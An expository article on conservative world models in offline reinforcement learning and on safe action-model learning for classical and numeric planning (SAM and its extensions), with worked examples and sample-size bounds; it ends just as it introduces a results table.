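# Conservative world models that only permit actions whose effects were observed

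## What it means to act only where the data reach

A conservative world model is a learned description of how an environment responds to actions, with a rule that keeps an agent from relying on the description where recorded experience does not support it. Planning researchers build this rule into symbolic lists of what each action requires. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of records, the rule penalizes or bans unfamiliar actions. Language model developers do something related when they keep a model close to an earlier reference model during training.

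The usual reason for restricting actions this way is that experimenting is too risky. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the examples of clinical trials and online education, where people are part of the environment, accurate simulators are hard to build, and an algorithm that tries things out can hurt someone. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) gives the example of nano-bots that deliver drugs inside a human body and probably cannot re-plan after a plan fails.

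### The setting

At each step an agent observes a *state*, a description of its situation such as a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs. It takes an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*, and the environment moves to a new state. A *transition* is the record of one step. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

The standard mathematical frame is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. The value of a policy π is the discounted reward it collects on average:

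J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

An offline agent does not know P and has only a fixed dataset of transitions. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions in the dataset, such as doctors, drivers or an older program. The *support* of the dataset is the set of state-action pairs it contains or, in looser usage, those the behaviour policy could have produced. *Coverage* is a matter of degree and depends on the policy being considered. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, measures it by the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often a policy would visit a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If a policy would spend a tenth of its steps on a pair that makes up a thousandth of the data, the largest ratio is at least 100. If the policy would visit even one pair that is missing from the data, it is infinite.

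Designers train a world model on the dataset to predict what follows from an action in a state. An optimiser then searches for the action or policy with the highest predicted value. It may be a planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains inside the model.

### Why optimisers find the model's errors

Suppose a warehouse has logged a delivery robot at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and the robot delivered 10, 20 and 30 parcels an hour. A straight line fits the log perfectly and predicts 60 parcels an hour at 6 metres per second, the fastest the motors can go. But the robot tips over at anything above 4 metres per second and delivers nothing. The optimiser picks 6 because it has the highest predicted value, even though nobody tried that speed.

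An optimiser compares many candidate actions and keeps the one with the best prediction, so it systematically favours actions that the model overestimates. Actions that the model underestimates are passed over. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the model greatly overestimates at least one of them.

Researchers call it *model exploitation* when a policy adapts to flaws in the learned model instead of to the true environment (*World Models*, a 2026 survey). *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) locates the weakness where data coverage is thin. The underlying cause is *extrapolation error*, the error of a learned model or value function on inputs unlike its training data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) described it for value functions, which estimate the long-run reward of an action.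 Such an estimate usually adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next action. If that next action never appears in the data, its estimate can be arbitrarily wrong, and the error spreads to the estimates for actions that do appear.

The experiments used a simulated hopping robot and a standard algorithm. In one experiment, two agents learned simultaneously from the same stream of experience, but only one chose the actions. The agent that did not choose them did far worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent received a million transitions from a trained expert but still drifted towards actions the expert would not have taken, because it had overestimated their value. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn.

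An agent that can act in its environment can recover from overrating an action. It tries the action, the disappointing result enters the data, and the estimate falls. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an agent learning from a fixed dataset can't correct itself this way.

The agent's uncertainty here is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of data rather than from chance in the world. Whether the robot stays upright at 6 metres per second is uncertain only because nobody has tested it at that speed, whereas the next roll of a fair die stays uncertain however many rolls one has seen.

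A model can also mislead an agent where data are plentiful. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with unlimited data and a single treatment, assigned uniformly at random at levels from 0 to 1, so the whole range is covered. The fitted model is accurate and calibrated over the data as a whole. Yet the optimised treatment achieves nothing, while the model can predict more than half of the largest possible outcome. This happens because the model has the wrong form and the optimiser chooses a level where its prediction is wrong as a result. Staying within the range of the data therefore protects an agent only if the model is right at the points the agent chooses.

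*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another while the real environment ranks them strictly in the opposite order. The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and sets of policies that can vary continuously. In these settings, any model that does not order the policies exactly as the real environment does will strictly reverse some pair, except in the trivial case where all policies score the same. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the predicted value and lowers the real one, the policies before and after it are the reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy in the set, the two orderings are the same. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

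The theorem is less alarming than the title, since a reversal worth a millionth of a reward counts as much as a disaster, and nothing in it guarantees that an optimiser will land on the reversed pair. A second result in the same paper is more useful because it puts sizes on things. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest error in any predicted transition probability (the total variation distance), and let ε be the largest reversal one will tolerate. No larger reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter, is at most

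H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, a reversal worth one step's maximum reward, H is 11 steps. Reducing the model error a hundredfold, to δ = 0.0001, raises H only to 101. Long plans therefore require very accurate models, because the error has to shrink roughly as the inverse square of the planning horizon.

Short plans may avoid the problem. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a method that plans a few steps ahead and re-plans at every step. On one simulated swing-up task, the paper found only small differences between predicted and actual returns. It says this is probably because the prediction horizon was short enough and re-planning made up for some of the model's inaccuracies. This agrees with the formula, but the evidence comes from a single task with three training runs.

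Conservative methods instead narrow the choice of policies. If the model is exactly right about every state and action that a set of policies can reach, it gives each of those policies its true value and so ranks them correctly. The warehouse robot could use its straight-line model without harm if it were confined to speeds between 1 and 3. However, it is hard to establish from the data alone where the model is right.

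### Two ways to draw the line wrongly

A rule that decides what the agent may do can permit an action that fails or forbid one that works. Suppose the warehouse robot may travel at any speed within some margin of a logged speed. With a margin of zero, it may travel only at exactly 1, 2 or 3 metres per second, so the rule forbids 2.5, which would have worked. A margin of 0.5 permits speeds up to 3.5 but still forbids 3.9, which also works. A margin of 2 permits 5, at which the robot falls over. The best margin is 1, but the log doesn't contain enough information to determine that.

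*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) treats the same trade-off in symbolic planning, where an action model lists the preconditions and effects of each action. A model is *sound* if every transition it permits is real, so every plan built from it works. It is *complete* if it permits every real transition, so it contains a plan whenever one exists, along with plans that fail. In classification terms, a sound model has perfect precision but lower recall, and a complete model has perfect recall but lower precision. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a model whose preconditions contradict each other permits no actions and is therefore sound.

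They compared the two kinds of model on four domains from a planning competition, using a score that combines precision and recall. The complete model generally scored higher when examples were few, but the sound model later overtook it. Given enough examples, both provably converge on the true model, so the trade-off eases as data accumulate. However, complete models improve by learning from failed attempts, which a cautious agent that never risks failure does not provide.

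### Optimism and pessimism

Reinforcement learning also has a long history of the opposite approach, which is to be optimistic about the unknown. In *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent starts with a model in which every untested action gives the maximum reward and leads to a fictitious state where every action gives the maximum reward. The agent follows the best policy for this model and records the result of each action. Once it has enough records of an action in a given state, it marks that entry "known", replaces the fictitious outcome with the observed frequencies, and plans again. Either the agent receives close to the best achievable reward, or its policy leads it with sufficient probability into something unknown, and it learns. Because the amount to learn is limited, the number of steps needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

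*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each option's estimated reward when the agent can still explore (optimism) and subtracts it when the agent cannot (pessimism). Suppose 70% of 200 patients recovered on drug A, and both of the two patients on drug B did. Che gives the uncertainty as roughly proportional to 1/√n for n records, or 0.07 for A and 0.71 for B here. An optimist scores A at 0.77 and B at 1.71, and therefore gives B to more patients and finds out whether the first two were lucky. A pessimist scores them at 0.63 and 0.29 and stays with A. Someone who compares only the averages also picks B, but learns nothing from doing so if the dataset is fixed.

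If drug B is better, a pessimistic algorithm never discovers it, but it can work with less informative data. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) shows that an algorithm that uses its estimates without adjusting for uncertainty may need data informative about every policy to guarantee a near-optimal choice, while a pessimistic one can do well without such data.

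Optimism also depends on being able to recover from mistakes. Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss a state in which every action but one leads somewhere very bad. A learner without prior knowledge cannot guess the right action and can learn it only by visiting the state many times. They therefore consider their results interesting mainly for environments in which every state can be reached from every other. Testing drug doses that could kill a patient falls outside that class, because death is irreversible.

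### Four design choices

Methods that confine an agent to its data can look very different, but each has to settle the same four matters.

A model that permits only observed actions needs a definition of "observed". The strictest definition requires the records to contain the same action in the same state, which is unworkable where states are continuous and never recur. A planner can instead generalise by logic. If an action succeeded both with and without some fact holding, that fact cannot be among its preconditions. Neural-network methods mostly rely on a similarity score, such as the distance to the nearest recorded example or the disagreement among several models trained on the same data. A score can be computed for any input, but someone has to choose the threshold, as with the robot's margin.

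Designers must also decide where to put the restriction. An action model can omit the doubtful transitions. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods that tie the learned policy to the behaviour policy, and others that learn a lower bound on the true value function. A separate run-time check can block an action just before the agent carries it out, leaving the model and the policy unchanged.

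Methods also differ in how they handle a step outside the data. A method may subtract a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh, treat the step as a failure that ends the episode, fall back on the behaviour policy, or hand the decision to a person. A strict planner returns no plan if it finds none that is permitted.

The methods differ most in what they guarantee. Stern and Juba guarantee that every plan their method finds will reach its goal, provided that actions have fixed effects and the recorded states are fully visible. Guarantees in reinforcement learning theory are more often probabilistic. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys a form in which the learned policy comes within a chosen distance of the optimum with at least a chosen probability. Jiang and Xie describe pessimistic algorithms with the more modest aim of doing about as well as any policy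 that the data cover.

These guarantees don't cover whether the outcome is good for anyone, which the word "safe" hides. Stern and Juba call an action model "safe" if every action it permits in a state is applicable there and leads to exactly the predicted state. Such a model could permit emptying a tank of solvent into a river, as long as it correctly predicts that the tank will be empty and the solvent will be in the river. Aineto and Scala call the same property "sound", which is less misleading.

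## Learning what actions require and do from successful runs

In classical planning, restricting an agent to what its records support guarantees that every plan works. A classical planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. It describes a state with *literals*, which are simple facts or their negations, such as "the truck is at A" or "the package is not on the truck". An action has *preconditions*, the literals that must be true before an agent can take it, and *effects*, the literals it makes true. The action changes nothing else.

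STRIPS, a formalism that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, describes actions this way, and the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) of 1998 provides a common file format. *Domain Model Learning for AI Planning* (Stern and Lamanna, 2026) illustrates PDDL with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which needs only one action, move(x, y, z), to move disc x from y to z. Its preconditions are that x is on y, that nothing is on top of x or z, and that x is smaller than z. Its effects are that x is on z instead of y, and that y is clear and z is not. A second file lists the discs, the starting arrangement and the goal, so the same action description works for any number of discs.

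Writing these descriptions by hand is hard. Stern and Juba showed how to learn them from *trajectories*, records of successful runs in which states and actions alternate. A person could produce such records by operating a robot manually. Later papers call this approach Safe Action Model (SAM) learning.

### From records to preconditions and effects

Take every recorded transition (s, a, s′) of an action a, where s is the set of literals true before it and s′ the set true afterwards. With intersections (⋂) and unions (⋃) over all these transitions, the true preconditions and effects satisfy

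∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

If a literal was false before at least one successful use of an action, the action does not require it. The preconditions are therefore among the literals that were true before every successful use, though some or all of those may have been true only by coincidence. A literal that was false before a use and true afterwards must be an effect, since only the action changes the state. If a literal was false after any successful use, it cannot be an effect.

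Stern and Juba credit these bounds to earlier work by Wang and by Walsh and Littman. Walsh and Littman made optimistic guesses within the bounds so that failed attempts would expose errors in the model. Stern and Juba instead take the cautious end of each bound, treating everything that was true before every observed use of an action as a precondition and only observed changes as effects.

Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, restate the bounds as three rules for a single transition:

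1. A literal that is false before the action is not a precondition.
2. A literal that is false after the action is not an effect.
3. A literal that is false before the action and true after it is an effect.

The algorithm starts by giving each action no effects and every possible literal as a precondition, including both "the truck is at A" and "the truck is not at A". No state satisfies all of these preconditions, so the model initially permits no actions. For each recorded transition, the algorithm deletes preconditions by rule 1 and adds effects by rule 3. It doesn't need rule 2, because the list of effects starts empty. After one pass through the records, an ordinary planner can use the model. An action that never appears in the records stays forbidden.

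### Why every plan works

The algorithm deletes a precondition only when the action has succeeded without it. The list therefore keeps all the true preconditions, though it may also contain unnecessary ones. Any state that satisfies the whole list satisfies the true preconditions, so the action will work there.

The predicted result must also be correct. Every effect on the learned list is real, because the algorithm adds only changes that happened, but the list may be missing some effects. Suppose unloading a truck also switches off a warning light, but the light was already off before every recorded unloading. The algorithm doesn't list "the light is off" as an effect, because the records never show the light changing, but it does list it as a precondition. So the model permits unloading only when the light is already off, and the missing effect makes no difference. The same reasoning covers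 any effect that the records never show as a change. Each step of a plan therefore leads to exactly the predicted state, and the plan reaches its goal.

*Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked SAM against three other learners, including OffLAM. In the goldminer domain, one action makes a certain fact false, but this change never occurred in the training runs. OffLAM left the effect out, and all its plans failed. SAM also left it out but kept the fact's absence as a precondition, and all its plans worked.

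Juba (2024) points out in *Action Model Learning Guarantees* that exact prediction is also useful when a designer forbids certain states during planning, because a plan that avoids them in the model will also avoid them in reality. The designer still has to know which states to forbid.

### Why the model cannot permit more

A planner using a conservative model may find no plan for a problem that has one. A better algorithm could not avoid this without more data or further assumptions. Suppose an algorithm dropped "the light is off" from the preconditions for unloading because lights seem irrelevant. The records are equally compatible with a world in which unloading requires the light to be off, and in that world a plan that unloads with the light on would fail.

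The learned model permits at least as much as any model that can be proved safe from the records alone. Juba and colleagues state this general theorem for any safe model consistent with the records. Read literally, that is too strong, because the true model is also safe and consistent, and it often permits more. Aineto and Scala include the restriction to provably safe models in their definition of the problem, requiring the learned model to be sound with respect to every model that fits the records, since any of them could be the true one. They prove that the cautious model permits exactly the transitions on which all the fitting models agree.

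### The truck and the package

The 2017 algorithm is *grounded*: it treats "drive from A to B" and "drive from B to C" as unrelated actions. Stern and Juba illustrate it with one truck, one package and three locations. In their first run, the truck drives from A to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads. The algorithm infers that driving from A to B requires the package to be at B, and that driving from B to C requires it to be on the truck. It drops these conditions when it observes the same drives with the package elsewhere. But it learns nothing about driving from A to C from observing drives from A to B.

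Juba and colleagues *lift* the algorithm so that it learns a single action, move(truck, from, to), from all the drives. The lifted algorithm replaces the objects in each transition with the parameters they fill, and considers only literals about those parameters.

In run 1, the truck and the package start at A, and the truck drives to B and then to C. In the first drive, A is "from" and B is "to". This action's parameters can express two facts, that the truck is at "from" and that it is at "to". Before the drive, the truck is at "from" and not at "to", and afterwards the reverse is true. The algorithm has now learned the action, so the second drive adds no information. The package's location never becomes a candidate precondition, because no parameter refers to the package.

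Run 2 has the same starting state as run 1. The truck loads the package at A and drives to B, so the algorithm learns what loading requires and does. In run 3, the truck starts at A and the package at B. The truck drives to B, loads the package, drives to C and unloads it, so the algorithm also learns about unloading, the last action.

| Action | First seen in | Learned preconditions | Learned effects |
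|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Run 1 | Truck at "from"; truck not at "to" | Truck at "to"; truck not at "from" |
| Load | Run 2 | Truck and package at the location; package not on truck | Package on truck; package not at the location |
| Unload | Run 3 | Truck at the location; package on truck; package not at the location | Package at the location; package not on truck |

Each action has one negative precondition that the true model lacks. These extra preconditions don't rule out any valid actions here, because they hold whenever the other preconditions do. For example, a truck at "from" is never also at "to".

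The three runs contain eight transitions. With three locations there are six possible drives, three loadings and three unloadings, so a grounded learner would need at least twelve transitions to observe each action once. (Juba and colleagues count only four drives, which makes ten.) Run 3 alone would have been enough for the lifted learner, and the resulting model also applies to trucks and towns that are not in the records.

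Lifting relies on the assumption that an action's preconditions and effects involve only its own parameters. For example, a second truck might block the depot gate, but the move action has no parameter for that truck. The learned model would therefore permit the move while the gate is blocked, and the plan would fail.

### When one object fills two parameters

To turn objects back into parameters, the algorithm must match each object to the parameter it filled. The match is ambiguous if the same object filled two parameters. In a concrete version of an example from Juba and colleagues, connect(x, y) takes two lamps, and its only recorded use is connect(lamp 1, lamp 1), after which lamp 1 is lit. The action may light x, y, or both, so this record isn't enough to determine what connect(lamp 1, lamp 2) would do.

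If the recorded runs leave it unclear whether an action lights lamp x, lamp y or both, the Extended SAM algorithm stores the ambiguity as a logical clause, "x lights up or y lights up". It replaces the action with *proxy actions*, restricted copies that a planner can use only where the ambiguity does not matter. One copy uses the same lamp as both x and y. Another requires both lamps to be lit already, and becomes usable once the action has been recorded working on lit lamps. When the planner has finished, the algorithm replaces each copy in the plan with the original action.

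Another record can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose someone uses connect(lamp 1, lamp 2) when lamp 1 is already lit, and lamp 2 stays dark. By rule 2, the action doesn't light y, so it must light x. Without such records, the number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of unresolved clauses. Juba and colleagues prove that Extended SAM is safe and that it, too, permits as much as the records can justify.

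### How many runs are enough

Plans are safe after a single run. More runs are needed to make the planner useful. Suppose new problems come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Let ε be the acceptable probability that a solvable new problem gets no plan, and δ the probability that an unlucky set of records leaves the learner short of that target. For the grounded algorithm, Stern and Juba prove that it is enough to have

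m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

runs, where |A| is the number of grounded actions, |X| the number of state variables, and d the largest number of values a variable can take. The truck example has 12 actions and two variables, the truck's location and the package's. The package's location has four possible values, because the package can also be on the truck. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 7,300 runs. With ten locations instead of three, it gives about 149,000.

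For the lifted algorithm, Juba and colleagues prove that

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · S + ln(1/δ))

runs are enough. S is the number of ways to fill the parameters of each type of fact with parameters of each action:

S = Σ Π arity(A, t)^arity(F, t)

The sum runs over all fact types F and actions A, the product runs over object types t, and arity counts the parameters of a given type. The fact type "truck at location" fits move in two ways, because move has two location parameters, and fits load and unload in one way each. "Package on truck" fits load and unload in one way each and does not fit move. S is therefore 6, and the bound is 20 × (2 × 1.0986 × 6 + 2.996) = 323.6, or 324 runs. This matches the published figure, which counts only the two fact types the paper declares for the example. The example's actions also use "package at location", which raises S to 8 and the bound to 412 runs. Neither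 bound depends on the number of trucks, packages or locations.

The formula contains a 3 because a fact can appear in a list of preconditions or effects as true, as false, or not at all. With two lists per action, there are 3^(2S) possible models. Suppose a model forbids at least one step in more than a fraction ε of runs. The algorithm can learn this model only if none of the m recorded runs contains a step the model forbids, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m. The bound makes m large enough that these probabilities add up to less than δ over all the models.

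The bounds are relative to the demonstrator who produced the records. If the demonstrator could solve only easy problems, the guarantee covers only problems of that kind. Offline reinforcement learning depends on the coverage of its data in a similar way.

A missing plan also doesn't mean that a problem is unsolvable. Suppose 90% of problems are solvable and the planner solves 95% of those. It then returns no plan for 14.5% of all problems, and 31% of these have a solution. Reducing that share to 5% would require lowering ε from 5% to about 0.6%, which would take more than eight times as many runs.

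### What the tests found

In practice the learner often needs far fewer runs than the bounds suggest. Juba and colleagues tested SAM on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition. They generated problems, solved them with the true model, and gave SAM one transition at a time until its model was equivalent to the true one. One run was enough in eleven domains, and two in the twelfth, which involves parking cars. A sliding-tile puzzle took one transition. A transport domain with up to 3,600 grounded actions took at most 24. FAMA, a learner without a safety guarantee, never needed fewer transitions than SAM and often needed more. On the largest floor-painting problem, for example, FAMA needed 52 and SAM needed 16.

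Aineto and Scala also found that the four competition domains they used were easy to learn. After the second problem, runs on further problems added almost no new transitions, so Aineto and Scala gave the actions extra parameters to make learning harder.

SAM's results are less favorable on the benchmark by Stern and colleagues, which covers 20 domains, with ten training runs in each, and tests whether the learned models can be used to solve new problems. None of SAM's plans failed. SAM solved every test problem in thirteen domains and 80% or 90% in three more, but only 20% in rovers, 10% in elevators, and none in nomystery and tpp. The 2021 tests, which covered twelve domains, included none of these four.

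The main cause was unnecessary negative preconditions. If a fact was false before every recorded use of an action, SAM requires it to be false for every future use, even where that rules out the only solution. None of the 20 true models has a negative precondition. OffLAM assumes that there are none, and it solved every problem in 18 domains. In the other two, goldminer and childsnack, all its plans failed. On this benchmark the assumption evidently took the place of a lot of data, but an agent that learns only from successful runs can't check whether it is true.

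### Models that fit the records but fail

OffLAM and FAMA are among the learners that look for a model consistent with the records. Consistency is a weak requirement when all the records are successes. Juba and colleagues describe a model with all the right effects and no preconditions. It is consistent with every successful run, yet under it the truck could unload a package that is in another town. FAMA's published proofs of soundness and completeness show that it returns only consistent models and finds one if any exists, so they don't rule out a model like this.

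A failed action contradicts any model that would have allowed it. Aineto and Scala use failures in an algorithm that tracks the *version space*, the set of all models that fit the data, by storing only its boundaries. The lower boundary is the most cautious model, the one SAM learns. The upper boundary is the most permissive model, which starts with no preconditions. Successes make the cautious model less strict, and failures add preconditions to the permissive one.

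An agent needs to record failures to show that a precondition is necessary, because successes can only show that one is unnecessary. In the truck example, suppose the agent tries to load a package at A when the truck is at A but the package is at B, and the attempt fails. The only unmet precondition in the cautious model was that the package be at A, so it must be a real precondition. If the truck had also been elsewhere, either unmet condition could have caused the failure, and the upper boundary would split into two alternatives.

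If the two boundaries meet, the algorithm has found the true model and can report this. If no model fits the data, either the data contain errors or the true model doesn't have the assumed form.

How useful the boundaries are depends on the domain. In the experiments, the cautious model did better in a block-stacking domain, where most attempted actions fail because the true preconditions are strict. The permissive model did well in two domains with a more even mix of successes and failures.

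### What the guarantee assumes

SAM's proof of safety assumes that an action always has the same effects in the same state. Suppose a door opens on most attempts but sometimes jams. SAM lists "the door is open" as an effect after the first success. It keeps that effect even if a later record shows the door staying shut, because it never applies rule 2. Its plans then rely on an effect that sometimes doesn't occur. Aineto and Scala's algorithm would detect the contradiction, since no deterministic model fits both records.

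The learner must also recognise which facts are true in a state and which recorded transitions are uses of the same action. Juba considers the need for action labels a severe restriction. Without labels, each transition might be a different action, and the learner could only memorise that the action worked in that exact state.

Preconditions must be lists of literals that all have to be true, but Juba and colleagues show how to allow alternatives such as "the truck has a ramp or the dock has a crane". If each has up to k options, the first term inside the brackets of the lifted bound rises to the k-th power. For the truck example with k = 2, this increases the bound from 324 runs to about 3,500. The approach can also handle effects that occur only under certain conditions, if those conditions are short. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided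 Exploration* (2026) tested a version of SAM for such effects, which predicted all the evaluation data correctly in several domains but often timed out because the learned preconditions were so complex.

Finally, the records must show the whole state without errors. If sensors sometimes misreport facts at known rates, Juba and colleagues expect a learner could still be safe with high probability. If the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, and the environment is random, they think learning a safe model is probably impossible. A missing fact can also make the model unsafe. For example, if the truck always had fuel but the records omit the fuel level, SAM will permit driving with an empty tank. Later versions of SAM relax some of these restrictions. The version in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) keeps the same three rules and adds quantities such as fuel.

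## Numeric quantities, hidden facts and chance in learned action models

Safe learning is harder when a state includes quantities such as fuel, because no set of records covers every value a quantity can take. N-SAM, the numeric version of SAM in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, handles true-or-false facts by the usual rules. For quantities, it treats each recorded use of an action as a point whose coordinates are the values just before the action. N-SAM permits the action only when the current values lie inside the *convex hull* of these points, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.

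Suppose a van has completed a delivery route three times: with 20 litres of fuel and a load of 100 kg, with 60 litres and 100 kg, and with 60 litres and 500 kg. The hull is the triangle with these corners. It includes 50 litres and 300 kg, so N-SAM permits that trip although nobody has tried it. It excludes 20 litres and 300 kg, which may be too little fuel. It also excludes 70 litres and 100 kg, since no recorded trip shows that extra fuel is harmless.

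N-SAM assumes that every numeric precondition is a linear inequality, such as "fuel minus a tenth of the load is at least 5". If two points satisfy such an inequality, so does every point on the line between them. The hull therefore lies inside the region where the action works.

N-SAM learns effects by linear regression, writing each new value as a constant plus a weighted sum of the old values. If the van finished its three trips with 14, 54 and 50 litres, only one formula fits: the trip uses 5 litres plus 1 litre per 100 kg. With two quantities, a unique formula requires three records that don't all lie on one line. With n quantities, it requires n + 1 records that don't all lie in a flat space of fewer than n dimensions. N-SAM forbids the action in every state until it has these records.

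An improved version, N-SAM*, works inside the slice. With only the first two trips on record, N-SAM forbids driving altogether, while N-SAM* permits it with a load of exactly 100 kg and between 20 and 60 litres of fuel. Many formulas for fuel use fit these records, including "6 litres" and "0.06 litres per kg". They all give the same result when the load is 100 kg, so it doesn't matter which one the regression returns. The paper proves that no safe learner can permit more from the same records. In Zenotravel, a domain about flying passengers between cities, N-SAM* solved 75% of the test problems after a few training runs, while N-SAM solved none. With more runs, the two versions converge.

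### Why a million records may not be enough

The bounds on how many runs a safe learner needs for true-or-false facts do not hold for linear inequalities. Watted, Mordoch and Stern, in *Learning Numeric Planning Domain Models From Positive Observations*, give an example from Goldberg's 1992 thesis. In it, an action has the precondition x ≥ y, and the states where the agent needs the action are spread evenly around a circle inside the permitted region.

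The convex hull of finitely many points on a circle is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners. A new state on the circle almost surely falls between two corners, just outside the polygon, so N-SAM forbids the action there. This remains true with a thousand evenly spaced records, even though their polygon covers more than 99.99% of the disc.

No other safe learner could do better. For any new point on the circle, a straight line can separate it from all the recorded points. The records are consistent with that line being the real precondition, in which case the action would fail at the new point.

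Learning is feasible if each precondition limits a single quantity, such as "fuel at least 20" or "load at most 500". The learner only has to record the lowest and highest values of each quantity at which the action worked. With k quantities and m recorded uses, a new use from the same source falls outside these ranges at most 2k/(m + 1) of the time, which is at most 6% for three quantities and 99 records. But the designer has to know that the preconditions have this form. In the van example, separate ranges would permit 500 kg on 20 litres.

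The circle is an artificial example, and N-SAM learns useful models on several benchmarks, but its coverage of the permitted region can grow very slowly. After 80 training runs, N-SAM recognised 65% of the applicable cases in Zenotravel, 36% in Depots and 3% in a Minecraft domain.

### Effects that depend on circumstances

Some actions have an effect only under certain conditions. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. Its algorithm, Conditional-SAM, starts by treating every combination of up to n facts as a possible trigger for every effect. It rules out a combination if the effect failed to follow it, or if the effect appeared without it. The second rule relies on the assumption that each effect of an action has only one trigger.

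Suppose the only patient who reacted had the rare blood type and was over 60, and the records leave both traits as possible triggers. Conditional-SAM permits giving the medicine to patients with neither trait, predicting no reaction, and to patients with both, predicting a reaction. It forbids giving it to patients with just one of the traits, because it cannot predict what will happen. (The exception is a patient who already has the reaction, since the prediction is then the same either way.)

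Every plan still works as predicted, but learning becomes expensive. With |F| facts, |A| actions, and ε and δ as in the earlier bounds, it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε) · [ |F||A| · (ln 3 + 2 ln 2 · (2e|F|/n)ⁿ) + ln(1/δ) ]

runs, where e is about 2.718. For 20 facts, 5 actions, and ε and δ both at 5%, this gives about 304,000 runs if triggers consist of one fact, 8.2 million for two facts and 132 million for three. The paper also proves that any safe learner needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with n. If the records lack some combination of facts, that combination might trigger an unwanted side effect, so a safe learner must not act on it. As with the other bounds, practice was kinder: in most of the six test domains, a few observations were enough to learn a model equivalent to the true one.

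### Hidden facts, chance and images

Le, Juba and Stern extended safe learning to incomplete records in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (2024). Their algorithm, PI-SAM, accepts states with missing facts, provided that the record marks those facts as unknown. For example, a record may list the fuel level as unknown but may not leave fuel out altogether.

When readings are visibly missing, the learner can safely drop a precondition only if a record shows the relevant fact both before and after the action. Suppose a record shows a warning light on before a truck unloads and has no reading afterwards. The ordinary rule would drop "the light is off" from the preconditions, because unloading worked with the light on. But unloading may have switched the light off, and the model would then wrongly predict that it stays on. Requiring both readings preserves the guarantee that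 every plan works. If each reading is missing half the time, independently of the others, only a quarter of the records qualify, so the learner needs about four times as many.

When actions have random outcomes, a model can no longer guarantee that its plans never fail. In *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (2022), Juba and Stern learn an interval for each effect's probability instead of a single outcome. For example, if a door opened on 90 of 100 recorded attempts, a standard 95% bound puts the true probability between about 76% and 100%. A plan that needs two such doors might succeed only 58% of the time. Juba and Stern prove that, with high probability, all the true probabilities lie in their intervals, and that planning with the model reaches the goal almost as often as the recorded policies did, or more often.

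No comparable guarantee exists for action models learned from images. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) lists LatPlan and ROSAME-I, which learn action models from visual input, among the methods whose plans may be inapplicable. SAM's rules don't protect against misread images, because a single false reading of a precondition permanently deletes it. If a vision system misreads a fact 1% of the time, a true precondition has a 37% chance of surviving 100 recorded uses of the action.

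### Adding a second, optimistic model

Mordoch and colleagues built an agent, NOAM, that starts with no records and learns by experimenting. Like Aineto and Scala's algorithm, it keeps a cautious ("safe") model and a permissive ("optimistic") one. N-SAM* learns the safe model from successful actions. NOAM builds the optimistic model by drawing boundaries between the points where an action worked and those where it failed.

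For each new problem, NOAM first looks for a plan in the safe model and then in the optimistic one. If it finds none, or if the optimistic plan fails, it explores, preferring actions whose success can't be determined from either model. The experiments allowed up to 50,000 failed attempts per episode, so this approach is better suited to simulators than to settings such as hospitals, where failed actions can cause harm.

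The paper proves that failures cannot enlarge the safe numeric precondition. Suppose a crane has lifted 2, 5 and 8 tonnes and failed at 12. Its limit could be anywhere from 8 to just under 12 tonnes, so lifting 9 could still fail. Similarly, the general proof shows that for any point outside the hull, some set of linear inequalities fits every success and failure but excludes that point.

The tests covered nine domains, with 80 training episodes in each. "Recognised" in the table is the share of truly applicable cases that a model permits. All figures are percentages.

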